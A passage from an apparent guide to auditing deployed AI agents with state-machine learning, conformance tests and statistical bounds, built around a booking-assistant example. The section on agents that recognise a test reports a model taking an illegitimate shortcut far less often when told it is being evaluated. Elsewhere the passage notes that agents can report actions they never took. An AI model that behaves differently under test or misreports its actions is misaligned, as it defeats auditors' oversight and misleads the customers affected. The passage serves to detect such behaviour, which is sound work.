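The first is a missed fault. Suppose the booking assistant skips the question at the fourth request in only 5% of sessions. The one test that can expose this passes 95% of the time, so the auditor has to run it 59 times for a 95% chance of seeing it fail. Since nobody knows in advance which test matters, the whole suite needs 59 runs. That takes 71,685 sessions and costs about $10,900 instead of $185.

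The second is a false alarm. If the agent departs from its usual behaviour in one message in 50, about 173 of the suite's 1,215 sessions will contain a departure even if the model describes the usual behaviour perfectly.

A majority vote over repeated runs removes most of these false alarms, but longer tests need more repeats because the agent can deviate from its usual behavior at any message.

Ferreira and colleagues designed their learning program to recover from some wrong answers. It stores all observations in a tree kept outside the learning algorithm. When a new observation contradicts an old one, the program revises the tree and restarts the algorithm. The algorithm can then reuse the answers still in the tree without querying the system again. At the end, the program returns the model that came up most often during learning, since a model based on a one-off wrong answer rarely recurs.

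They tested this on 36 state machines of real systems with up to 66 states, replacing symbols at random to simulate noise. Their program produced a correct model in 95.5% of runs, compared with 79.5% for the usual arrangement with majority votes. Across the two methods, an average of 66.3% of tests went into checking models rather than building them.

It is unclear how much noise the program can tolerate, because the text gives the chance of a wrong symbol as 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, but the figures and the analysis give 0.01%, 0.05% and 0.1%. The higher values would be in the range an auditor might expect from an agent, while the lower ones would be far below it.

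Every simulated system was also deterministic, so the experiments could treat all variation as noise. The program's voting rule accepts an answer once the query has been repeated at least five times and 80% of the results agree. If an agent skipped a confirmation in one session out of 20, this rule, like any majority vote, would usually hide the omission.

Kocsis and colleagues extend the W-method to non-deterministic machines, in which the same input can lead to several next states. Such machines partly describe an agent, but the theory assumes that the tester can know whether a sequence can ever lead to acceptance. A single accepting run shows that it can, but if no run has accepted, the tester cannot rule out that a later one will.

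Statistical guarantees work better, provided they concern a rule rather than an exact match with a deterministic model. The auditor draws random sessions and counts how many break the rule. The calculation is the same whether violations are rare because few sessions reach the hidden state or because the agent only sometimes misbehaves there. If n independent sessions contain no violation, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the violation rate is below about 3/n, which is 0.3% for 1,000 sessions.

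For the assistant that skips the question 5% of the time, a random 30-message session has about a 3% chance of exposing the fault at the fourth request. About 100 sessions would give a 95% chance of seeing it and cost $60. That is far cheaper than running the systematic suite 59 times, but only because random inputs reach the counter easily. Some faults are behind a combination lock, meaning that only a specific sequence of inputs reaches them. For such a fault, 1,000 clean sessions could support a failure rate below 0.3% in random sessions, but anyone who knew the sequence could still trigger it.

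These calculations also assume that the agent stays the same throughout testing. If the operator edits the prompt halfway through, no input caused the change, so no choice of k would have covered it.

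## When the system changes during or after the observation

A deployed agent can change in several ways without any input from the tester, such as when someone edits its prompt. The learning and testing methods described so far assume that no such change occurs and that each output depends only on the inputs since the last reset.

| What changes | How it shows in the traces | What the learner wrongly assumes | What helps |
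|---|---|---|---|
| Time passes | Outputs vary with the length of a pause or the time of day | Only the order of inputs matters | Waiting as an input, timed models, a clock the auditor can set |
| Other people use the system | An option disappears between two messages or two sessions | Nobody else sends inputs | Separate data, a second test account |
| Features depend on the account or region | Sessions agree within an account and disagree between accounts | Every session starts in the same state | Fixed accounts, repeats on several of them |
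| The operator installs a new model, prompt or tool | Old outputs up to some date, new ones afterwards | All traces come from one machine | Version stamps, sentinel tests |
| The agent takes the session for a test | Often no sign within the audit | Testers and customers get the same behaviour | Realistic sessions, comparison with customers' traces |

Sentinel tests are fixed sequences that the auditor reruns at intervals, like the one suggested earlier for detecting incomplete resets.

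### Pauses and clocks

Suppose the booking assistant drops any request that the customer has not confirmed within ten minutes. An auditor runs the session r, y twice, answering immediately the first time and more than ten minutes later the second time. The assistant cancels the booking in the first session and does nothing in the second. The log contains a conflict, although the assistant followed its rule both times.

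The simplest remedy is to treat waiting as an input. If w means "wait 15 minutes", then w moves the assistant from Pending to Idle, and an ordinary learner can infer the rule. The auditor must still choose a suitable wait. If a request is still open after one minute and has expired after 60, repeatedly halving the interval finds the limit to within a minute in six tests.

Those tests do not show whether a new message restarts the countdown. To find out, the auditor can send r, wait six minutes, send r again, wait another six minutes and send y. If the assistant cancels the booking, the second request restarted the countdown.

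Timed models represent such rules directly. In a Mealy machine with timers, a transition can start or stop a timer, and a timer that reaches zero triggers a transition. *Active Learning of Mealy Machines with Timers* (Bruyère, Garhewal and colleagues, 2024) presents the first algorithm that learns a class of these machines entirely from outside. The algorithm, an extension of L#, reasons about the order of events and can answer each of its questions with a finite number of timed runs on the real system. A prototype learned realistic benchmarks efficiently. *Compositional Automata Learning of Timed Synchronous Systems* (2026) cites learners for related models with one clock or several.

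Timers measure the time since an event, so they do not cover a rule such as "free cancellation until midnight". To test such a rule, the auditor needs a sandbox with an adjustable clock or must run the same session before and after midnight.

### Other customers, accounts and regions

If another customer takes the last seat on a flight, the assistant may offer the seat in one message and refuse it in the next. A learner that receives only the auditor's inputs will treat this as random behaviour. In a sandbox with its own data, nobody else can take the seat. The auditor can then add a second test account and include its actions in the alphabet, such as "the other customer books the last seat", so that the learner can choose when they happen.

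Differences between accounts are easy to miss because an audit that uses only one account will produce consistent traces. Operators often introduce a feature to a fraction of their customers first. If one account in ten has a new cancellation rule, an auditor with three randomly chosen accounts has a 73% chance of missing it. The auditor would need 29 accounts for a 95% chance of including at least one with the rule.

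Some operators assign the new version by session instead. The results then look like noise, but a session that has one of the new behaviours will usually have the others too. The auditor should therefore compare whole sessions before treating the odd replies as unrelated.

### New models, prompts and tools

Every trace should carry the date, the account, the region and whatever the operator discloses about the versions of the model, prompt and tools. A customer using the chat window usually can't see these versions. An auditor with access to the harness can record more. The Model Context Protocol (2026), a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools, helps with part of this task.

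Under the Model Context Protocol, a tool server can notify the harness that its list of tools has changed. The protocol's documentation says that servers must send this notice only to programs that have asked for it. In an example from the protocol's Python library, the agent calls a tool that adds another tool, and a program that receives the notice fetches the list again. In that case the agent's own action caused the change, so a state machine can represent it as an ordinary transition.

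An auditor can't rely on the notice alone. GitLab's *Implement MCP List Changed Notification handler endpoint* quotes the specification, under which servers that support the notice "SHOULD" send it, a recommendation rather than a requirement. The harness may also ignore the notice. A user reports in *MCP*, a feature request on the forum of the coding tool Cursor, that Cursor's command-line agent kept its old tool list until the session restarted. Two sessions running at the same time can therefore have different tools if one began before the update, so the auditor should record when each session started.

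The protocol's July 2026 revision made several changes that affect an audit:

- Servers must state how long a program may keep a copy of the tool list. If they allow an hour, an agent may work from a list that is nearly an hour out of date.
- Servers should return the tools in a fixed order. The auditor can then store a hash of the list with each trace and compare the hashes.
- Servers should identify themselves in every result, which gives the auditor another stamp to record.
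- The protocol no longer has sessions of its own. A server that needs to remember something between calls issues a reference, and the agent passes it back as an ordinary argument. A tool log will therefore show that the server is keeping some state, although not what that state is.

None of this reveals a new language model or prompt, or a tool whose code has changed while its entry in the list stayed the same. The auditor needs sentinel tests to detect those changes, and can also use the functional tests that AgentEval writes.

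One session can exercise all 21 transitions of the booking assistant's seven-state machine. The auditor sends y, n, r, r, n, r, y three times, then r, y, n. These 24 messages cost 48 cents and take four minutes at the rates in the earlier query budget. The session cancels four bookings, so the auditor should run it in a sandbox and check that the operator updates the sandbox together with the live agent.

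This session checks every output but not every next state. Suppose an update makes n reset the counter to zero once the customer has completed three cancellations. The last message of the sentinel test still gets the output "nothing", and the session ends before the change has any visible effect.

At the earlier rate of one unusual reply in 50 messages, about 38% of these 24-message sessions will fail even though nothing has changed. The auditor should therefore repeat a failed test before concluding that the system has been updated.

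Small changes in frequency are harder to detect. Suppose an update raises the share of sessions in which the assistant skips the confirmation from 1% to 5%. An auditor who accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm needs about 280 sessions from before the update and 280 from after it for an 80% chance of detecting the increase. An auditor who runs one sentinel test a day would need months to collect that many.

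### Agents that recognise a test

*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs during pre-release testing. A model can consider this without acting differently, but *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) found that a related model, Claude Fable 5.2, behaved very differently when told it was being tested. The test was a honeypot, a task that offers a tempting but illegitimate shortcut. When the prompt began by saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the model took the shortcut in 7% of runs, compared with 34% without that sentence. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%.

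The post calls its findings very tentative, since they come from a couple of days' work, and the comparison used a single environment. But an audit with the same problem would understate the rate of misbehaviour by a factor of almost five.

Repeating the tests would not expose the error, because if every session in the audit looks like a test, the outputs will be consistent and the inferred machine will predict them correctly. The error comes from the abstraction, which uses r both for requests that look like a customer's and for requests that look like a tester's. Conformance tests are especially easy to recognise because they contain sequences that customers rarely produce, such as saying yes twice before asking for anything and then withdrawing a request that was never made.

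An auditor can make the sessions less conspicuous by using accounts with ordinary names and booking histories and by placing the unusual inputs within a plausible conversation. If the operator shares customers' traces, the auditor can look for input sequences that occur in both those traces and the audit, and compare how often each output follows them.

The auditor can also repeat peralice's experiment by running the same sessions with and without a sentence that announces a test. A clear difference means the ordinary audit results may not apply to customers. If there is no difference, either the announcement doesn't affect the agent or the agent had already recognised the unannounced sessions as tests.

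### Choosing between old and new answers

When the same inputs produce a new output, a learner has to choose which output to keep. Ferreira and colleagues designed their conflict-aware program to handle both noise and changes in the system. Its Reviser component corrects the tree of observations when a new result contradicts it, without needing a signal that the system has changed.

The Reviser can resolve a contradiction in favour of the newest answer or the most frequent one. Choosing the most frequent answer is sensible when noise causes the contradictions, but it can hide an update for a long time. Suppose an auditor sends the booking assistant a single r every day. For 40 days the assistant asks for confirmation. Then the operator installs a new prompt, and from day 41 the assistant cancels immediately.

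| Day | Times it asked | Times it cancelled | Newest answer | Most frequent answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | 0 | asks | asks |
| 41 | 40 | 1 | cancels | asks |
| 43 | 40 | 3 | cancels | asks |
| 79 | 40 | 39 | cancels | asks |
| 80 | 40 | 40 | cancels | cancels |

The most frequent answer is wrong for 39 days. It changes on day 80 only because Ferreira and colleagues break ties in favour of the later answer.

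The dates reveal the update much sooner. By day 43, three of the 43 tests have ended in cancellations, all in the last three days. If these were isolated accidents, equally likely on any day, the chance that all three would fall in the last three days would be one in 12,341. A temporary outage could also produce this pattern, but the pattern is reason enough to investigate. The auditor should therefore store the date of every answer as well as the totals.

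Keeping the newest answer means that a single odd reply can replace a correct answer, and that old answers nobody has retested stay in the tree. Suppose the operator lowers the limit in the hidden rule, so that the assistant stops asking after one cancellation instead of three. The auditor runs r, y, r and gets an immediate cancellation. The Reviser removes the older answers that contradict this result. But the tree also contains the session r, n, r, y, r from before the update, in which the last request got a question. The new result doesn't contradict that session, so the Reviser leaves the session in the tree.

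A model built from this mixture would imply that customers who first withdraw a request still get the confirmation question after a cancellation. No version of the assistant had that rule. A conformance test that happened to repeat the old session would correct the error. An auditor who knows the date of the update should start a new tree and use the old one only for ideas about what to test.

The success rates reported earlier come from experiments with noise, so they do not measure how well the program follows an update. Ferreira and colleagues list a trial on a real changing system as future work. In the experiments, the Reviser kept the newest answers, but the program returned the most common model. For a changing system, the researchers recommend choosing the most recent model, since the most common one could describe a version that no longer exists.

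### Learning a new version from an old model

After an update, much of the old model is usually still right, so adaptive learning uses it to choose the first queries. The old model supplies access sequences, which may still lead to the same states, and distinguishing sequences, which may still tell those states apart. The learner sends both to the new version and builds the new model from the outputs. Mistakes in the old model can therefore waste queries, but the learner does not treat them as evidence about the new version.

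Ferreira, van Heerdt and Silva (2022), in *Tree-Based Adaptive Model Learning*, start from the decision tree from an earlier run. Each leaf represents a known state and holds an access sequence for that state. After an update, their algorithm sends every access sequence through the tree again, using the new version's answers at each branch. It deletes any leaf whose sequence no longer ends there, then builds a model from the remaining leaves and continues learning as usual.

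The three researchers tested this on randomly generated machines. After 10,000 queries, they either made a few random changes to a machine or attached a new feature with three states. The program always needed fewer queries than starting again did, and typically 25–30% fewer than the best earlier adaptive method, but it had to be told when the change happened. Progress sometimes stalled just after the change, because the old model was so close to correct that random tests took a while to find a difference. An auditor who uses random sessions to look for a small update will have the same difficulty.

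Access sequences can become useless even when most of the behaviour is unchanged. If the booking assistant now requires customers to log in first, it will answer every step of every old sequence with "please log in". The old distinguishing sequences still work, but only after the login.

*State Matching and Multiple References in Adaptive Active Automata Learning* (Kruger, Junges and Rot, 2024) addresses this problem by matching states by how they behave rather than by how they are reached. Its algorithm, an extension of L#, finds the old state whose outputs agree best with those recorded so far for a new state. It then tries the sequences that distinguished that old state from others. In the login example, the state just after the login would match the old Idle-0.

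They tested the algorithm on six models of real protocols, which they altered in 14 ways. In three of these ways, the new system combined the original machine with a heavily altered copy of it. The table gives the total number of inputs in millions, including those for equivalence queries, over 30 repetitions.

| Type of change | L#, starting again | With the original model | With the original and the altered copy |
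|---|---|---|---|
| Eleven simpler types, added together | 487.1 | 11.6 | not applicable |
| Combined machine, first type | 100.1 | 68.1 | 25.7 |
| Combined machine, second type | 313.9 | 141.1 | 35.3 |
| Combined machine, third type | 234.9 | 7.2 | 3.2 |

For the simpler changes, using the old model reduced the work by a factor of about 42. The reduction was much smaller for two of the combined machines. In one of them, the algorithm wrongly matched states from the altered copy with states from the original, and a version that accepted only exact matches did better.

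These changes were artificial, but Kruger and colleagues also used successive versions of real software, including development branches of the security library OpenSSL. There, their algorithm often needed a quarter to a half as many inputs as the tree-based method from 2022.

Before relearning the model, an auditor can check whether it still holds. For the booking assistant's seven-state machine, the W-method with k = 0 gives at most 56 tests with 378 messages, which cost less than $8. If the assistant's replies don't vary, these tests will expose any update that leaves it with seven states or fewer, including the changed counter that the 24-message sentinel test missed. But an update can also add states, so an auditor who wants the same assurance as before has to rerun the larger suite on the new version.

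### Diagnosing a failed replay

Suppose an auditor replays a session and the booking assistant cancels where the machine predicts a question. The cause could be noise, a wrong abstraction, a state that the machine lacks or a change to the system. The following steps help to distinguish them:

1. **Read the transcript.** The labeller may have mistaken a question for a cancellation, in which case nothing has failed. The auditor should save the exact wording, pauses, account and version stamps before doing anything else.
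2. **Repeat the failed session three times, word for word.** If one message in 50 gets an unusual reply, the chance that the same step goes wrong in at least two of three repeats is about 0.1%. If the predicted question comes back every time, the failure was noise or a rare behaviour. A cancellation without consent belongs in the audit report either way, and the auditor should run more sessions to estimate how often it happens.
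3. **Search the log for an older session with the same symbols.** If there is none, the machine's prediction was a guess based on state merging. The auditor should run the sentinel tests. If they pass, the machine probably lacks a state, and the failed session can serve as a counterexample for the learner. If they fail repeatedly, the system has probably changed.
4. **If there is an older session, replay it word for word.** If the old output comes back, the abstraction is too coarse. The auditor can then swap the wording, fare, account and pauses one at a time to find the detail that matters.
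5. **If the older session now gets the new output, repeat it on a fresh account with restored data.** If the old output comes back, the reset was incomplete, and earlier sessions had left something behind, such as a cancellation counter that belongs to the customer.
6. **If the new output persists, treat the system as changed.** The auditor should stop adding new traces to the old tree and run the 56 tests to find out how much of the old model still holds.

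The third step can give the wrong answer if an update affects only behaviour that nobody had recorded. Suppose the log contains no session with a fourth cancellation, and the auditor now finds that the fourth goes through without a question. The hidden rule may have been there from the start, or the operator may have added it last week. The sentinel tests would pass in both cases if none of them reached a fourth cancellation. To tell which happened, the auditor needs an older trace with four cancellations or a copy of the old version to test.

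An auditor reporting on how the assistant behaves now may not need to know which it was, but the answer matters a great deal if a customer complains about a booking the assistant cancelled in March.

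## Turning the model into statements about what the agent can and cannot do

A customer whose booking the assistant cancelled wants to know whether the assistant can cancel a booking without asking, and the operator may reply that it cannot. An auditor has to turn the state machine into statements like these, and a claim that the assistant can do something needs different evidence from a claim that it cannot.

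### One session against all of them

The single session r, y, r, y, r, y, r, which ends in a cancellation, is enough to show that the booking assistant can cancel without a yes. An update to the assistant can make this finding out of date, but no other session can refute it. The auditor should still repeat the session, in case the labeller misread a reply, and look up the booking, because an agent can report a cancellation it never carried out.

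Saying that the agent cannot do something is a claim about every possible session, but the auditor can run only some of them. The claim therefore holds only for the version of the agent tested and for accounts like those the auditor used, assuming the real system lies within the fault domain of the tests.

*Black Box Checking* (Peled, Vardi and Yannakakis, 1999) calculates the effort needed to find out whether a sealed machine can get stuck in a state where no input works. Suppose the machine has at most n states and p inputs. A tester who already knows a path to such a state can prove that the machine gets stuck with about n + p inputs, fewer than n to reach the state and p to try every input there. Without knowing a path, the tester may need roughly p^(n−1) inputs, because the machine could be a combination lock, where only one sequence of inputs leads to that state. With six states and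 ten inputs, that is about 16 inputs compared with 100,000.

Claims about the past also take less evidence to contradict than to support. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, gives the example of an invented firm that claims a person approves every email its agent sends to outsiders. If the log of approvals is complete, one email without an approval contradicts the claim. To support the claim, the auditor needs a record of every such email from a source the agent doesn't control, such as the firm's mail gateway, and a matching approval for each. If a necessary record is missing, the auditor gives the verdict "undecidable" and names the record.

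Zhao proves that the agent's own log is never enough to support such a claim. Suppose the agent sent two approved emails and logged both. If it had also sent an unapproved third email and left it out, the log would be the same, so no reliable rule can return "supported" from that log. Signing the log doesn't help, since a signature protects only the entries that exist. Zhao cites an experiment in which a tamper-evident log kept by an agent's harness exposed none of 28 planted omissions and fabrications, while a log kept outside the harness exposed all 28.

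If the operator can supply complete records, the auditor can establish whether the assistant cancelled anything in March without a yes, which may be all that the customer's complaint requires. The claim "the assistant cannot cancel without a yes" also covers future sessions, so logs alone cannot establish it.

### Marking what nobody tried

A finished diagram doesn't show which transitions the auditor observed and which the learning algorithm filled in. To separate them, the auditor can pick an important action, such as cancelling a booking, and give every transition one of three marks. "Seen to happen" means that at least one trace contains the action from that state. "Seen to be refused" means that someone tried the input in that state and the action did not follow. The auditor adds the number of tries to this mark. "Not tried" means that no trace contains the input in that state.

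The four sessions that produced the two-state machine in the section on passive learning give these marks:

| State and input | Times recorded | Mark for "cancels a booking" |
|---|---|---|
| Idle, r | 5 | seen to be refused (the assistant asks first) |
| Idle, y | 2 | seen to be refused |
| Idle, n | 0 | not tried |
| Pending, r | 1 | seen to be refused |
| Pending, y | 2 | seen to happen |
| Pending, n | 2 | seen to be refused |

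The marks depend on which situations the algorithm merged into one state. The two recorded cases of y in Idle came at the start of a session and after a withdrawn request. Nobody said yes straight after a completed cancellation, but the table covers that case too, because the algorithm merged all three situations into Idle. For irreversible actions, the auditor should mark the points of the observation tree as well as the states, so that a yes straight after a cancellation counts as "not tried".

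Lin and colleagues make a similar distinction in a diagram of the airline agent's workflow. Solid arrows show moves they observed, and dashed arrows show moves a test will attempt, such as insisting on a cancellation the agent has refused.

### What a refusal is worth

If an agent always responds the same way to the same inputs, one refusal shows that it will always refuse that sequence. But an agent built on a language model may refuse once and comply the next time. Suppose it complies with probability p on each try, independently of the others. The chance of n refusals in a row is then (1 − p)^n. After n refusals and no successes, the 95% upper confidence bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5%, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For large n this is close to 3/n, the bound used earlier for random sessions, because ln 0.05 is about −3.

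| Refusals in a row | Success rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

Customers can also try more than once. If the true rate is at the upper limit, someone who makes another n tries has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. After 300 refusals, one of the next 300 customers to ask could still get through. An auditor should write "refused in 300 of 300 tries" rather than "cannot".

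The calculation assumes that the tries are independent and equally likely to succeed. Twenty requests in one session aren't independent, because the language model usually receives its earlier refusals with each new request. If the outcome depends on the account, 300 tries on one account show nothing about the others. The auditor can choose the wording, account and time of day at random for each try, but the bound then applies only to the average success rate over that mixture. For example, a 1% bound over 200 phrasings is compatible with one phrasing that works every time.

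### Searching the machine for violations

A program can search an inferred machine for every route to a forbidden action. But the machine may include routes that don't exist in the real system and omit others that do. The five-state machine that RPNI built for the booking assistant includes a cancellation that the real assistant never makes, and the two-state machine omits the cancellation that the assistant does make at the fourth request.

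Both errors come from merging states that are distinct in the real system. Isberner, Howar and Steffen (2013) explain in *Learning register automata* that active learners such as L* never make the opposite mistake of splitting one real state into two, provided the system's answers are reliable.

Black-box checking, which Peled and colleagues proposed, detects false routes by trying them on the system. The auditor writes the rule as a small state machine that follows a session and raises an alarm when the session breaks the rule. For the booking assistant, this machine only has to record whether the last reply was a request for confirmation. A program runs this machine alongside the current model to search for a session that raises the alarm. If there is none, and the system also passes conformance tests up to an assumed limit of n states, the program reports that the system obeys the rule.

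On the five-state machine, the shortest session that raises the alarm is r, y, y. The real assistant does nothing at the second yes, so the learner corrects the model. The machine also contains the session r, y, r, y, r, y, r, and the real assistant does cancel at the end of it.

A rule that holds in the model may still fail in the system, so a "cannot" depends entirely on the conformance tests. Peled and colleagues calculated that, in the worst case, finding an existing fault in a system with l states and p inputs takes on the order of l³p^l steps, ignoring a smaller term. If the auditor assumes the system has at most n states, concluding that there is no fault takes a further l³p^(n−l+1) steps, a number that grows with the gap between n and l. Without such a limit, the auditor can report only that either the system obeys the rule or the system and its shortest violation are too large for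 the tests to have reached.

*Quick Bug Detection through Black-Box Checking* (Pellen, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026), a later account of the experiments on 77 models, also reports how many queries it took to finish the check. On systems that obeyed at least one rule, finishing took on average 92% of the queries that full learning needed, compared with about 3% for finding a violation. An auditor would need more queries, because the researchers simulated the systems and could stop as soon as the model was correct.

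A rough model is often enough to find a fault. One controller had 3,966 states, but models with about 14 exposed violations of five of its 17 rules. However, a single run that finds no faults is weak evidence that there are none. Together, 50 repetitions of the program found 304 of the 310 known violations, while an average run found 278.

### What other access adds

Material from the operator makes some "cannot" claims easy to support. If the agent has no tool that can cancel a booking, including general ones such as a web browser, no conversation can make it cancel one.

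| Material | What it can settle | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Tool manifest, the list of tools the agent may call | Which actions are out of reach in this version | Whether the agent will use a tool it has |
| Permission and approval settings | Whether code enforces the confirmation or only the prompt requests it | Whether the settings were in force on a given day |
| Server logs | What happened in customers' sessions, including changes that no reply mentioned | Sequences nobody tried and events nobody logged |
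| Source code of the harness | Counters, limits and rarely used branches | What the language model will decide, and whether the live agent runs the same code |

In Zhao's example, the manifest shows that the firm's agent may send email to any address, but not whether it did so in March. The test framework in *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (2026) logs every tool call and takes snapshots of the environment before and after each run, and does not use the agent's own reports as evidence. An auditor with such snapshots could confirm that a cancellation reported as refused left the booking unchanged.

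Reading the source code can greatly reduce the number of queries needed. If the booking assistant stopped asking after 25 cancellations instead of three, the W-method would need about 2 × 10²⁴ tests to guarantee finding the rule from the two-state model. An auditor who finds the number 25 in the code needs only one session of 51 messages. Long random sessions could also find this counter.

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that queries from outside cannot support strong assurances. As with conformance tests, a finite number of queries guarantees nothing without further assumptions. They add that an outsider cannot examine a component such as an output filter separately, and that the results depend on which inputs the auditor thought of. A developer who knows the tests can also correct the system's answers to them without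 fixing the underlying flaw.

As a remedy, they propose white-box access to the model's weights and internal activity, and "outside-the-box" access to source code, documentation, deployment details and the developer's own test results. For the booking assistant, the source code would be more useful than the weights, because the counter is in the harness.

Casper and colleagues use "grey-box" to mean partial access to a system's inner workings, such as the probabilities with which a model chooses its words. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses it to mean access to the logs, prompts, tool-call records and orchestration settings, but not the model's weights. Because the term's meaning varies, an audit report should list the materials the auditor received instead of relying on the label.

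Testing from outside is also worthwhile when the auditor has documents. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, because it gives concrete evidence about the system itself and works regardless of the system's internal design. The paper's claim that the results are guaranteed to match how the system behaves in practice is too strong for agents, which may recognise a test or run differently in a sandbox. According to *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026), outside researchers and users often see behaviour that controlled tests miss. But *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that outsiders' access to leading AI systems depends on the developer's discretion and is often limited to queries.

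More queries can sometimes make up for less access. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small neural networks as simulated auditors for three tasks:

- To estimate how differently a classifier treats two groups, more queries helped more than a view of the classifier's internals.
- To detect whether a developer had substituted the answer to a different query, an auditor with only the classifier's yes-or-no output did no better than chance, however many queries it had.
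- To detect lies by language models, 100 transcripts with a view of one internal layer worked slightly better than 3,000 transcripts without it. The scores were 0.92 and 0.90, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

In the third task, further layers added little. Even with full access and the most data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on kinds of lies absent from the training data. None of the tasks involved hidden state, so the figures don't show how many sessions a server log or a look at the code could replace. They suggest that an auditor should decide which claim to test before negotiating over access.

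### A sample statement for the booking assistant

Zhao recommends settling the claim, its scope, the necessary records and the decision rule before examining any records, and provides a worksheet for this. The statement below adapts the worksheet to an inferred state machine, using invented figures. The auditor worked in a sandbox, found the hidden rule, and also tried a fourth input, o, a request to cancel a stranger's booking.

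| Entry | Statement |
|---|---|
| Claim tested | The assistant never cancels a booking unless the customer has just said yes to its question. |
| Version | Sandbox copy of release 4.2, tested 1–4 December 2026. Hash of the tool list attached. The operator states that the live agent has the same model and prompt. |
| Accounts | Two new test accounts in one region, with bookings restored after every session. |
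| Alphabet | Inputs r, y, n and o. Outputs "asks", "cancels", "withdraws", "refuses" and "nothing". Mapper and phrasings attached. |
| Records | Transcripts kept by the auditor, and the booking database before and after each session. |
| Sessions | 3,340 in total: 600 for learning, 1,680 for conformance tests, 1,000 random sessions of 30 messages with r, y and n, and 60 repeats of chosen sequences. |
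| Model | Seven states. All 21 transitions for r, y and n tried. |
| Can | After three completed cancellations in a session, the next request cancels a booking at once. This happened in 20 of 20 repeats, so the claim is false. |
| Cannot, on the conditions below | Before the third completed cancellation, no sequence of r, y and n cancels a booking without a yes. |
| Tests passed | All 560 tests of the W-method for the seven-state model, three runs each. |
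| Depth covered | k = 2. The "cannot" holds if the same inputs always get the same outputs and every real state lies within two inputs of a known one. |
| Random sessions | No exception to the "cannot" in 1,000 sessions. With 95% confidence, fewer than 0.3% of sessions generated this way contain one. |
| Seen to be refused | o at the start of a session and o with a first request pending, 20 times each. The success rate could still be as high as 14% in either case. |
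| Not tried | o in the other five states, pauses of more than a minute, older accounts, other regions, and any request outside the alphabet. |
| Expires | When the model, prompt, tools or harness changes, when a sentinel test fails repeatedly, or on 4 January 2027, whichever comes first. |

If the operator removes the hidden rule, the version changes and the whole statement expires. The auditor can then start again from the two-state model, which needs only 80 tests for k = 2. Those tests are too short to show whether the old counter is gone, so the auditor should also replay the session with four requests.
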